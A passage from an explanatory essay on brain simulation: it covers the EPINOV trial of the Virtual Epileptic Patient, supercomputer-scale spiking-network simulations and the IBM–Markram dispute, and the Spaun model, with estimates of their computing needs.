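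By November 2023 the trial had enrolled 356 patients at 12 French centres, and the team had produced 166 reports from the model, according to Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023). At a meeting in December 2025, Jirsa presented what the organisers called first insights, and a colleague described two cases. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, a report of that session, gives late 2026 as the expected end of the evaluation phase, with data analysis to follow. The investigators do not appear to have published outcome figures by early October 2026, so there is still no evidence from a randomised trial that the model helps patients.

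The trial is probably also too small to detect a rise of five percentage points in the proportion of patients who become seizure-free, though a rise of that size would matter to them. Suppose half the control group become seizure-free. If all 356 patients had surgery and the groups were equal in size, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. But only 28 of the 53 patients in the retrospective cohort had an operation. If the same proportion have surgery in EPINOV, the rate would have to rise to about 70 per cent for the same chance of detection.

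The trial could have a disappointing result even if the model's predictions were right, because doctors are free to ignore them. Freethink reports that the team also plans to model patients in the control group after their operations. The researchers could then check whether patients did better when their surgery happened to match the model's predictions, although this comparison would not be randomised.

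### What the model can't tell a surgeon

The 162 regions average about 16 square centimetres of cortex each, so the model can't show which part of a region to remove. It leaves out the hypothalamus, where some patients' seizures begin, and doesn't account for the direction in which currents flow through the folded cortex. Makhalova and colleagues found that in several patients it couldn't properly separate a deep part of the cortex from a neighbouring structure beneath it. Sometimes quite different patterns of brain activity fit the same recordings, and then the zone remains uncertain however long the program searches.

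The model also can't predict whether an operation will damage a patient's speech, movement or memory. This is a serious limitation, since seven of the 25 patients who had no operation in the retrospective study were turned down because of that risk. Surgeons have to assess it in other ways, such as psychological tests and knowledge of which areas control language and movement.

Adding cognition to the model wouldn't help it locate seizures. The Epileptor can't recognise a word or remember a face, but a patient's seizures can start in the same place whatever she is thinking about. Doctors need the model to reproduce when each region joins a seizure and how removing some regions changes that timing.

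A different clinical question can require a more detailed model, even for the same patient. Doctors sometimes apply weak currents to the brain to provoke a seizure and see where it begins. To simulate this, the model must represent how the electric field spreads through the folds of the cortex. EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twins* reports that only the high-resolution version can do so.

### A question about a drug

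Questions about medication require a different sort of model, because the Virtual Epileptic Patient can represent a drug only as a change to one of its existing numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a high value of K might represent a patient taking an epilepsy drug. But the model cannot be used to calculate how much a given dose would change K, and two drugs that changed it equally would look identical.

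Carbamazepine, a common epilepsy drug, acts on the sodium channels that start a spike. It binds mainly to channels that have recently been active and delays their recovery. A neuron can still fire an occasional spike, but not the long, rapid bursts typical of a seizure. A modeller could represent this in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations by making the slow gate, h, reopen later, but the Epileptor has no such gate.

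A drug model may also need several kinds of neuron. In Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy usually caused by a faulty sodium channel gene, drugs that block sodium channels often make the seizures worse. A likely reason is that the fault mainly weakens inhibitory neurons, and the drug weakens them further. A model with one excitability value per region couldn't distinguish a drug that weakens inhibitory neurons from one that calms excitatory neurons. BioSpaun, a version of the Spaun model, contains neurons with ion channels, and its builders used it to simulate a drug that blocks sodium channels.

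At the rates estimated for Blue Brain, a drug model of just 1,000 detailed neurons needs roughly 1,000 to 40,000 times as much computing power as the Virtual Epileptic Patient needs for the whole brain. Averaged over the brain's 86 billion neurons, the Virtual Epileptic Patient uses about 0.002 FLOP/s per neuron, and the drug model uses at least 100 billion times as much. Predicting how strongly a new drug binds to the channel would require a molecular simulation, which needs far more computing power than the drug model for the same amount of tissue.

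Simulating a small circuit might be enough to compare two drugs, because the drugs act on the same channels throughout the brain. It wouldn't help a surgeon decide where to operate, since that depends on how the regions of one patient's brain connect and which are too excitable.

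## Brain-sized simulations on supercomputers

The Virtual Epileptic Patient models a whole human brain as 162 regions and runs on a laptop. Since 2005, several teams have instead simulated as many separate neurons as the largest available computer could hold. Most of them wanted to find out what a computer could do, though headlines compared the results with cats, monkeys and people.

### A human-sized network on 27 processors

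On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a network the size of a human brain. According to his own description, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 10^11 spiking neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The simulation took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, so it ran 4.3 million times slower than real time.

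Even at one byte per synapse, storing the connections would have taken 1,000 terabytes. TCU 360, a student news site that reported on a lecture by Izhikevich, put the data at more than 10,000 terabytes. A cluster of 27 processors in 2005 could not have stored either amount, so the program almost certainly regenerated the connections each time it used them.

*Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) describes a modern version of this trick. A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, called a seed. If each neuron has its own seed, the program can work out a neuron's targets when that neuron fires, deliver the spikes and then discard the list. This takes extra arithmetic but very little memory, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) because they usually have spare capacity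 for arithmetic. Knight and Nowotny ran a model of the macaque visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single GPU. It ran up to 35 per cent faster than an earlier simulation on over 1,000 supercomputer nodes.

Regenerating synapses from a seed instead of storing them works only if a rule can generate the wiring. When synapses change with experience, their new strengths must be stored, and *Large brain simulations* notes that Izhikevich's human-sized simulation had no plasticity. A copy of one person's brain would have to store every synapse, because no seed will reproduce that person's particular connections.

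His run also allows a rough estimate of the computing power required. Twenty-seven processors at 3 billion cycles per second complete 3.5 × 10^17 cycles in 50 days, or about 350 per synapse. That is too few to update every synapse every millisecond, so the program must have worked on synapses mainly when spikes arrived. At one operation per cycle, the same program would need 3.5 × 10^17 operations per second to run in real time, about a third of the 2008 roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

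The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which electrodes also record from real brains, and groups of its neurons moved between active and quiet states, but the network had no task to perform.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM had a more practical aim: to simulate possible designs for neuromorphic hardware before anyone built them. Neuromorphic hardware is electronics that imitate the way brains process information, and the US defence research agency DARPA was paying several groups to develop it. Such chips typically keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many of those circuits do nothing until a spike arrives. The approach is attractive because the brain is efficient, running on about 20 watts.

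*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, November 2009) reported two simulations that filled the memory of Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The simulation with more neurons had 1.6 billion of them and nearly 9 trillion synapses, which the team said exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Each neuron was modelled as a point without branches. The synapses were more detailed, with four types of channel and strengths that changed according to a learning rule.

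The group's simulations up to then show how much the slowdown depends on the size of the time step. *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) lists a rat-scale simulation from 2007 that ran ten times slower than real time with one-millisecond steps. The cat-scale simulation used steps of a tenth of a millisecond and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, although the same page also mentions a run that was only 83 times slower. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), an article from Berkeley Lab, whose Horst Simon took part in the work, overstates the simulation's speed by calling it "near real-time".

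Modha and his co-authors predicted that a human-scale simulation in real time would need over 10^18 FLOP/s and about 4,000 terabytes of memory. The page doesn't show the calculation, but its other figures lead to nearly the same result. Dawn performed 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s and ran a model 4.5 per cent the size of the human cortex at 1/83 of real time:

5 × 10^14 × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Dividing Dawn's 144 terabytes by 0.045 gives 3,200 terabytes. So the figure of 10^18 FLOP/s is for a larger version of Dawn running the same program equally efficiently. It covers only the cortex, at about 2 × 10^14 synapses, and counts the machine's full speed even if the program could not use all of it. A more efficient program would have produced a lower estimate for the same neuroscience.

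The team compared the model with biology by delivering a stimulus and watching activity spread through the cortical layers. They considered the pattern remarkably similar to results from experiments on real brains. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does during sleep. In a film of the simulation, the stimulus has the shape of the IBM logo, but Modha warns viewers that the network is not learning the logo. Nobody had trained it to do anything, and he writes on his page that the cat-scale simulation does not do what a cat does, such as chase rats.

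### Markram's letter

On 23 November, five days after the announcement, Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project wrote to IBM's chief technology officer. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quotes him calling the work a "hoax" and a "PR stunt", and saying it was "light years away from a cat brain". His main scientific complaint was that the simulation used point neurons, which have no branches and no detailed ion channels. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him saying that such neurons are "missing 99.999% of the brain". He also denied that the computing was new, writing that anyone with a big enough machine could simulate a billion interacting points.

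IBM doesn't appear to have published a formal reply. Before the announcement, Modha had conceded that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he also corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, insisting it was only "cat-scale".

Markram was right that the model did nothing a cat does. His criticism of its Gordon Bell Prize was weaker, because the prize rewards achievements in high-performance computing. It is hard to keep 147,000 processors busy while they exchange the spikes of a billion simulated neurons. Ben Chandler, who worked for a rival team in the same DARPA programme, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle that many processors. He was impressed that IBM had spread the work so evenly that the load varied by only 0.3 per cent between processor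 cores.

IBM and its partners still deserve some of the blame. Vu presents the result as significant progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities", but a test of software on a large machine offers little support for that claim. Markram was not consistently cautious about such claims either. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) quotes him saying in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

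The details a model needs depend on its purpose, so counting the missing ones also can't settle whether it is good enough. Markram wanted to explain cortical tissue, so a neuron without ion channels was useless for much of his work. A chip designer testing whether spikes will overload the connections between processors needs realistic numbers of spikes travelling realistic distances. Simulating ion channels would slow the test without making it more informative.

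### Six times as many neurons as a person

Three years later, IBM simulated far more neurons, and this time it specified the simulation's purpose. The company was designing a neuromorphic chip called TrueNorth, built from small blocks that each contain neurons, synapses and the wires between them. Its Compass program simulated large numbers of these blocks on an ordinary supercomputer. *10^14* (Modha, 2012) reports a network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses that ran on 262,144 processor cores, 388 times slower than real time. The network's long-distance wiring followed a map of the macaque brain. A second run, on 1.57 million cores of the Sequoia supercomputer, simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time.

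The Sequoia network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 260 synapses, while a human neuron has thousands. The number of synapses per neuron was based on the chip rather than on any brain. The Sequoia run reached DARPA's target of 10^14 synapses with an unusually large number of sparsely connected neurons. Modha states that the team had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain".

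The 65-billion-neuron run also shows how far a computer's rated speed can exceed the arithmetic in the model. Its neurons fired an average of 8.1 times a second, so its 16 trillion synapses handled about 1.3 × 10^14 spikes per simulated second. Updating every neuron each millisecond, at ten operations per update, would add 6.5 × 10^14 operations. In the 388 seconds it took to simulate one second, the machine's 16 racks, each rated at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could have performed 1.3 × 10^18 operations, more than 1,000 times the total. The comparison is loose because the neurons in Compass don't rely on floating-point arithmetic, but most of the machine's capacity clearly went unused or into work other than the neurons' arithmetic. Sorting spikes, sending them between processors and waiting for them to arrive all take time.

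Those delays are the useful result for a chip designer. IBM used Compass to check designs for errors, estimate power consumption and test applications before the chip existed. It presented the finished TrueNorth chip in 2014, with a million neurons, each with 256 synapses.

### Colombo's argument

In *Why build a virtual brain?*, the philosopher Matteo Colombo (2016) argues that at least some large brain simulations teach researchers about the computer rather than the brain. He uses the 65-billion-neuron run to question the usual account of simulation, in which scientists model something in the world and run the model to draw conclusions about that thing.

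He treats the brain as a benchmark because it performs well on very little power and in a volume of about 1.4 litres. Simulating a network with about as many neurons as a brain, and similar wiring, is therefore a demanding test of a computer's memory, processors and communications. The team can measure how far the machine falls short of the brain and look for the part of the design responsible.

The main result of the Compass run, which concerned scaling, fits this description. Engineers measure scaling in two ways. For strong scaling, they keep the network the same size and measure how much faster it runs on more processors. For weak scaling, they enlarge the network along with the number of processors and check whether the running time stays constant. Colombo reports that Compass scaled nearly perfectly by both measures. This result helps people plan bigger machines, but it would be equally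 true if the macaque's brain worked on entirely different principles from the model.

He then takes up Markram's complaint about realism, which rests on the argument that engineers who use the brain as a template should copy as much of it as possible. Colombo rejects the premise that models can be more or less realistic in general. The features that matter depend on what the modeller wants to find out, and the wiring mattered for a test of scaling but the ion channels did not.

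He thought brain-inspired AI was held back by a lack of general principles of neural computation that would let a single system learn, form concepts and reason under uncertainty. Theories of the brain were piecemeal and sometimes contradicted each other, so nobody could say how to arrange a billion artificial neurons to make them useful. Modha had said much the same in 2009, when he admitted that neuroscientists couldn't yet say how to wire up a cognitive system.

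AI systems without realistic neurons have since become far more flexible than any Colombo could point to, which supports his view about realism. His view about principles is less clearly right, because engineers achieved this flexibility largely by training big networks on a lot of data rather than by first working out how brains achieve it.

Colombo accepts that large simulations can help explain some biophysical phenomena in networks of neurons, but he doubts that they were revealing how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Blue Brain's calcium experiment in simulated rat tissue doesn't contradict his view, because it explained a change in the rhythm of firing, not the rat's behaviour.

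### The later simulations

Some later work fits his argument closely. In 2013 researchers simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, taking about 40 minutes for each simulated second. Gizmodo reported that they had connected the synapses at random and weren't trying to reproduce real brain activity. Simulating a randomly wired network can test a computer's memory and communication, but it reveals almost nothing about how a particular brain is organised.

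A much smaller model has helped people study both brains and computers. In 2014 Potjans and Diesmann described a circuit of about 77,000 spiking neurons, representing the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, to explain how its wiring shapes its activity. *Building on models* describes how the circuit then became a standard test for simulators and neuromorphic chips. On SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine, setting up the circuit at first took hours for minutes of simulated time. Slow setup also led the developers of Knight and Nowotny's software to build connections directly on the GPU.

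The best test of Colombo's argument is a human-scale simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai, which Wenlian Lu and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) reports that it had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on more than 14,000 GPUs. The neurons were simple and all of one kind. Each simulated second took about one to two minutes to run, depending on how often the neurons fired.

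Lu's group wanted their model to resemble a human brain at work, so they compared it with functional MRI scans, which track the oxygen in blood. This oxygen rises where neurons are active. Using a method called data assimilation, the team adjusted the model until its simulated blood signals followed the scans, both for a person at rest and for a person judging images. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier account of the platform, lists medicine, brain–machine interfaces and brain-inspired AI among the platform's intended uses.

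Comparing the model with brain scans tests more than the hardware, but the scans can check very little of what the model contains. If the scanner divides a 1.4-litre brain into cubes three millimetres across, there are about 52,000 cubes, with an average of 1.7 million neurons each. The scan records only one number per cube every second or two, so a vast number of different firing patterns would produce the same scan. Adjustments to the model also help produce the match, as they do in the Virtual Epileptic Patient. A good fit would be evidence for simulating 86 billion neurons only if a network of, say, 86 million fitted the same scans clearly worse.

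Much of the technical advance was in communication. The 14,000 GPUs couldn't all send spikes directly to each other without clogging the network, so the team put them into groups. GPUs within a group exchange spikes directly, and a bridge forwards messages to other groups. The GPUs carry on computing while some data are in transit. Wang and Aimone say that the experiments represent the brain only "in broad strokes", and they devote more space to the engineering.

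They also estimate that the simulation used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine for roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, so today's largest supercomputers should be about big enough to simulate all of them. (The share of synapses would be nearer a twentieth with the total of 10^15 they cite elsewhere in the article.) But these machines may not run the model in real time. If a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s also took one to two minutes per simulated second, real time would require around 10^20 FLOP/s at the same efficiency. Wang and Aimone point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers would like to simulate them much faster than real time.

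In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers led by Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, prioritizing detail over the number of neurons. The simulation had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and used compartment models of neurons with branches and ion channels. It ran about 32 times slower than real time. At the highest rate estimated for Blue Brain's neurons, simulating 9 million of them in real time would take 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a seventh of Fugaku's record speed. If the team had most of the machine, the amount of arithmetic alone can't explain why the simulation ran slower than real time.

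The researchers want to use the model to study how seizures or the damage from Alzheimer's disease spread through the cortex. This would add to knowledge about brains, and the branches and channels could matter for the answer. So far, they have shown only that such a model runs at a usable speed. If the model predicted something about seizures and an experiment in mice then confirmed it, that would be good evidence against extending Colombo's conclusion to this model.

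Work on JUPITER, the exascale machine at Jülich in Germany, is at an earlier stage. In late 2025 Markus Diesmann and his collaborators described a way to build spiking networks across thousands of GPUs, which so far is also a result about computing. They expect it to allow networks of about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex.

There is nevertheless a scientific reason to simulate networks at full size, which Colombo says little about. In a simulation of a small piece of cortex, noise has to replace most of the neurons' inputs, as it did in Blue Brain's later models. Shrinking a large network causes a different problem. If 100,000 neurons represent 10 million, each must either receive fewer inputs or share more of them with its neighbours, and both change how strongly the neurons' firing is correlated. A full-size network avoids both problems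 if researchers have measured the connections it needs. Einevoll and colleagues argue that large simulations will probably be indispensable for connecting what single neurons do with what whole systems do.

### Why equal neuron counts don't mean equal ability

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 10,000 | Spiking, no learning | 4,300,000 |
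| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | 5,000 | Point, with learning | 83–1,000 |
| IBM, Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 | Digital point | 388 |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | Digital point | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10 trillion | 6,000 | Point | 2,400 |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 560 | Point | 60–120 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Compartment | 32 |

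The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to its abilities. The Sequoia network had more neurons than anything else in the table, including the human brain, but it had virtually no abilities. Even the number of synapses is a poor guide, since Izhikevich's network had about as many as a human brain and couldn't do anything either.

Colombo repeats a story from the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith as a warning that people often don't know which quantity to scale until they try. In 1962 researchers gave an elephant called Tusko 297 milligrams of LSD, a dose scaled up by body weight from the drug's effects on cats and monkeys, and he died within two hours. The number of neurons in a computer model, like body weight, is easy to measure but may be the wrong quantity to scale.

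What a network can do depends on which neurons connect and how strongly. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their model of a fly's brain, the number of neurons stayed the same, but the response to sugar almost vanished. Most of the networks in the table are more like the shuffled model than the original. Their builders drew connections at random, or from statistics about which types of cell and which regions tend to connect, because nobody had measured the individual synapses.

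During the cat dispute in 2009, IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Fifteen years later, Shiu and colleagues simulated a fair part of that reaction with point neurons even simpler than IBM's, and about 13,000 times fewer of them. They had a map of a fly's actual wiring, which didn't exist in 2009. So Markram's objection to point neurons was too sweeping, at least for a reflex, and simulating one didn't require IBM's extra billion neurons.

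Brains also acquire much of their ability through experience, and these simulations run too slowly to get much of it. The Fudan model takes one to two minutes to simulate one second, so ten years of childhood would take at least 600 years. The model would also need a body or some other source of experience, and learning rules that work. An engineer who wants a capable system has no reason to start by simulating 86 billion neurons.

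## Spaun: a small brain model built to perform tasks

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo designed a brain model around the tasks it should perform. The model, Spaun, has only 2.5 million spiking point neurons, one for every 34,000 in a human brain, but it can recognise handwritten digits, remember lists, count and complete patterns. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith (2012) argues that larger simulations had not addressed how complex brain activity produces complex behaviour, a central problem of neuroscience.

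Spaun has one eye, which can't move, and one arm. The eye receives 28-by-28-pixel images of single characters, and the arm, which has simulated mass and length, writes the answers. An experimenter selects one of eight tasks by showing the letter A and a digit. The model succeeds if the same network can switch quickly between all eight tasks and perform them much as people do, making some of the same mistakes.

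### Calculating the connections

Eliasmith's group calculates most of Spaun's connection strengths instead of training the network. Their method, the Neural Engineering Framework, treats the firing of a group of neurons as a code for a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each neuron has a preferred direction, e, and fires most when the vector x points that way. The current entering the neuron is

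current = α × (e · x) + b

where α is the neuron's sensitivity and b is a constant background current. To read a function of x from the group, the program multiplies the activity of each neuron, a, by a fixed decoder, d, and adds up the results:

f(x) ≈ Σ a × d

The program chooses the decoders that make the average squared error as small as possible over a sample of values of x.

In an invented example, two neurons represent a number x between −1 and 1. The first fires 100x times a second when x is positive, and the second fires −100x times a second when x is negative. Each is otherwise silent. If x is −0.5, only the second neuron fires, at 50 spikes per second. Decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 turn this into −0.5, which is x. Decoders of 0.01 and 0.01 turn the same spikes into 0.5, the absolute value of x. The connections can therefore compute a different function without any change to the neurons.

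The connection from neuron i to neuron j must deliver the answer as a current, so its weight is

w = αⱼ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

A receiving neuron with a sensitivity of 200 and a preferred direction of +1 would have weights of 2 and −2 in the first case, and 2 and 2 in the second. Real neurons respond less neatly, so Spaun needs many more neurons for each function. According to the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, calculating the weights this way takes several orders of magnitude less computing than learning the same function in a spiking network.

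The visual system is an exception. The team trained it by machine learning on natural images and handwritten digits to compress the 784 pixels of an image into 50 numbers. Only its last stage uses spiking neurons. Converting the earlier stages would have added about 250,000 neurons, too many for the computers the team could use.

### Remembering a list and completing a pattern

In the list task, Spaun sees several digits for 150 milliseconds each, then a question mark, and has to write the digits back in order. After compressing an image, the model converts it into a vector that stands for the number. It combines this with a vector for the position in the list, using an operation called circular convolution (⊗), which mixes two vectors into a third of the same length. For the list 3, 2, 4, the memory holds a single sum:

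memory = (first ⊗ three) + (second ⊗ two) + (third ⊗ four)

In response to the question mark, a model of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, redirects signals from storage to recall. The network reverses the mixing for the first position, which yields a rough version of the vector for three, and the motor areas turn that into an arm movement. The network repeats this for the other positions.

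The items interfere with each other because they share one memory, which fades within seconds. When shown 4 2 5 3 4 2, Spaun may write a dash in place of the 3. Like people, it recalls the first and last items best. Eliasmith's group ran the task 40 times for each list length, varying the neurons at random to imitate different individuals. Seventeen of 22 human averages fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals. The test is fairly lenient, because 40 runs at 80 per cent accuracy give an interval about 25 percentage points wide.

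The pattern task imitates part of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Given 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4 and a question mark, Spaun should write 5. The vector for each number is the previous number's vector combined with a fixed vector for "add one". Spaun compares successive digits to estimate the change from one to the next, then applies the average of its estimates to the last digit.

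Spaun wrote the right answer in 75 per cent of its 40 runs. The paper reports an adjusted success rate of 88 per cent, against 89 per cent for people on similar problems. The team adjusted the score because people taking the test choose from eight answers. They assumed that when Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the eight answers to two and picked correctly half the time. If it had instead guessed among all eight, its score would have been 78 per cent.

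Spaun recognises 94 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, while people recognise about 98 per cent, though the human figure comes from a different collection of handwriting. When counting silently, it takes 419 milliseconds per number, within the human range of 344 ± 135 milliseconds. The timing match is more impressive than the digit score because the team didn't adjust the model's timing to fit. The timing depends mainly on how long signals last at four types of synapse, and the team took those durations from laboratory measurements.

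### Two and a half hours for each second

Spaun used 24 gigabytes of memory and took about two and a half hours to simulate one second, roughly 9,000 times slower than real time. The team ran it on two clusters belonging to SharcNet, a Canadian computing consortium. The neurons' arithmetic accounts for little of this slowness. The table assumes that each neuron fires 100 times a second, which is high for a brain but plausible for Spaun.

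| Spaun in real time | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.5 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Connections | 8 billion | 1 | 100 | 8 × 10^11 |

A laptop with enough memory that sustains 10^10 FLOP/s could do this arithmetic in under 90 seconds per simulated second. The clusters took over 100 times as long, so the software must have spent most of its time on other work or used the hardware inefficiently.

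Published counts of Spaun's connections also differ. The figure of 8 billion comes from a later paper by Eliasmith's group. Slides published by BCS (2013), the British professional body for computing, give 1.25 billion, based on an assumed 500 or so inputs per neuron. *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014) gives 60 billion. At 100 spikes per second, the total computing power required would range from about 1.5 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

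A program can avoid most of this work, because each weight is a product of a decoder and a preferred direction. Suppose two groups of 1,000 neurons communicate through a vector of ten numbers. Instead of storing a weight for each of their million connections, the program can store 10,000 numbers for the decoders and 10,000 for the preferred directions, and send only the vector between the groups. *An efficient SpiNNaker implementation of the Neural Engineering Framework* reports that splitting the weights this way reduces memory use by around 90 per cent.

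According to the BCS slides, Spaun would need an estimated 25,000 processor cores to run in real time on the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker. In *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, Mundy then showed that a central part of the model needed only a twentieth of the cores previously required. With further savings in communication, he concluded, SpiNNaker could run Spaun in real time, 9,000 times faster than the original simulation. The model and its tasks stayed the same, so the slow run in 2012 is weak evidence of how much computing those tasks require.

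### Detailed neurons in a model that behaves

Henry Markram, who wanted ion channels in his models of cortex, said of Spaun, "It's not a brain model". Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) responded in *BioSpaun* by replacing Spaun's point neurons, one area at a time, with detailed neuron models that each have 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. They left the rest of Spaun unchanged, so this is close to a controlled comparison of two levels of detail in a model that performs tasks.

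The detailed neurons were less accurate at the simplest job, passing a signal from one group to another, with a typical error of 0.21 against 0.1 for point neurons. However, Spaun's behaviour hardly changed. It still recognised 94 per cent of digits with detailed neurons in the highest visual area, and it counted and remembered lists as before with detailed neurons in a frontal area that tracks the current task.

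The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the method takes the neurons' responses into account when it calculates the connections. The team also strengthened synapses on distant parts of the dendrites to compensate for the signal lost on the way to the cell body. The detailed neurons were therefore doing a job designed for point neurons. The result shows that these tasks don't need the extra detail, but not whether dendrites would let a differently designed network do them with fewer neurons.

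The detail was useful for simulating a drug. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels, which point neurons lack. Eliasmith and colleagues blocked some of the sodium channels in Spaun's visual area. Spaun recognised digits almost as well with half the channels blocked, but did no better than chance with 72 per cent blocked.

In the frontal area, blocking about 20 per cent was enough to disrupt behaviour. In the counting task, Spaun took in the starting number and began to count, but often failed to finish and gave no answer. In the list task, it stored the digits correctly and started to write them, but its accuracy fell to chance after two items. Both failures occurred because the drug prevented the frontal neurons from maintaining a record of which task Spaun was performing.

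Nobody has checked these predictions in animals, and the team calls the work preliminary. They also didn't test whether a model that needs less computing power would have produced the same failures. A modeller could measure how blocked channels change the response of one detailed neuron, then give Spaun's point neurons that altered response. If Spaun failed in the same way, simulating the drug would require detailed neurons only for the initial measurement.

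The paper doesn't report how much computing the detailed neurons added. At the rates estimated earlier for Blue Brain, a neuron with 20 pieces needs between 1.6 × 10^7 and 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Ten thousand such neurons, 0.4 per cent of the model, would need 0.2 to 5 times as much computing as the whole original Spaun in the table. Replacing all 2.5 million neurons with detailed ones would take 4 × 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 50 to 1,200 times as much as the original. There is no sign that this would make Spaun perform its tasks any better.

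### Two guidelines for large models

In 2014 Eliasmith and Trujillo proposed that people building large brain models should tie them closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the amount of detail. They worried about projects in which modellers insist on one "correct" level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it.

BioSpaun follows the second guideline, which suits most purposes of a brain model. The team could study the drug by adding ion channels only to the area it acted on, which avoided the extra computing needed to simulate them everywhere else. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) says his group uses simple neurons because large models need so much computing, and puts sophisticated ones only in small parts of the system.

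The first guideline is too narrow as a general rule. Eliasmith (2014) defends it in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* by arguing that a model without behaviour is hard to compare with much of what researchers know about the brain. That is a good reason for anyone who wants to explain thinking or movement, but the Virtual Epileptic Patient and Blue Brain's circuit can serve their purposes without performing any task.

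### Who supplied the abilities?

A serious objection to Spaun is that its builders designed its abilities into it. They chose the vectors for numbers, decided what each area would do, and wrote the rules by which the basal ganglia switch between steps. Spaun could count the first time it was run, without having to learn as a child does. Its connections change with experience in only one task, a game in which it learns which of three choices brings the most reward, and it can't learn a completely new task. Spaun may therefore show how a brain could perform these tasks, but not how a brain acquires these abilities.

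Eliasmith's group concedes that Spaun explains little about how a brain develops. But they argue in the supplement that spiking networks can learn every component of Spaun by a biologically plausible rule, and that they calculated the connections only to save computing. They add that learning the parts one at a time wouldn't address the harder problem of how a real brain learns while it is running, without damaging what it can already do. Spaun does this to a small extent, since learning in the gambling game doesn't impair its performance on other tasks.

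The reply is only partly convincing. The learning rule needs a signal that measures the neurons' error, and the group admits that nobody knows how a brain would generate such signals and direct them to the right places in a structure as complex as Spaun. They also say that learning may require far more computation as the vectors get longer. Spaun therefore needs little computing power partly because it leaves out the learning and relies on its designers' knowledge instead. The FLOP/s needed to run the model don't include the work of acquiring that knowledge.

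It is unclear whether the method could scale up to general ability. The group's best evidence that it could is that the pattern task added only 900 neurons to the model, because it reuses areas that other tasks already need. A new working memory would take about 200,000. The group also knows of no obstacle in principle to adding more areas and tasks. But a task adds so few neurons only after somebody has worked out how to do it with the existing parts. For general ability, people would have to work this out for an enormous range of tasks, or the model would have to work it out for itself.

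Miłkowski approves of Spaun because its builders say what it should explain, namely rapid switching between tasks, but he notes that no neuroscientific data could directly test its overall architecture. A different design might perform the same eight tasks equally well. Spaun does make narrower predictions, for example that people should be as good at saying which digit came third in a list as at saying where in the list a given digit came.

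The later version, Spaun 2.0, partly answers the complaint about new tasks. Choo's *Spaun 2.0* describes a model with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks, which can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and adapt its arm to unfamiliar forces. It can also follow instructions. In a demonstration Eliasmith showed in 2023, the model detected that one set of numbers went up by two, then added two to every number in a different list. An experimenter can combine instructions in ways the builders never specifically prepared for, but only using the small vocabulary of symbols and operations they built in.

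## What working AI systems show about the estimates

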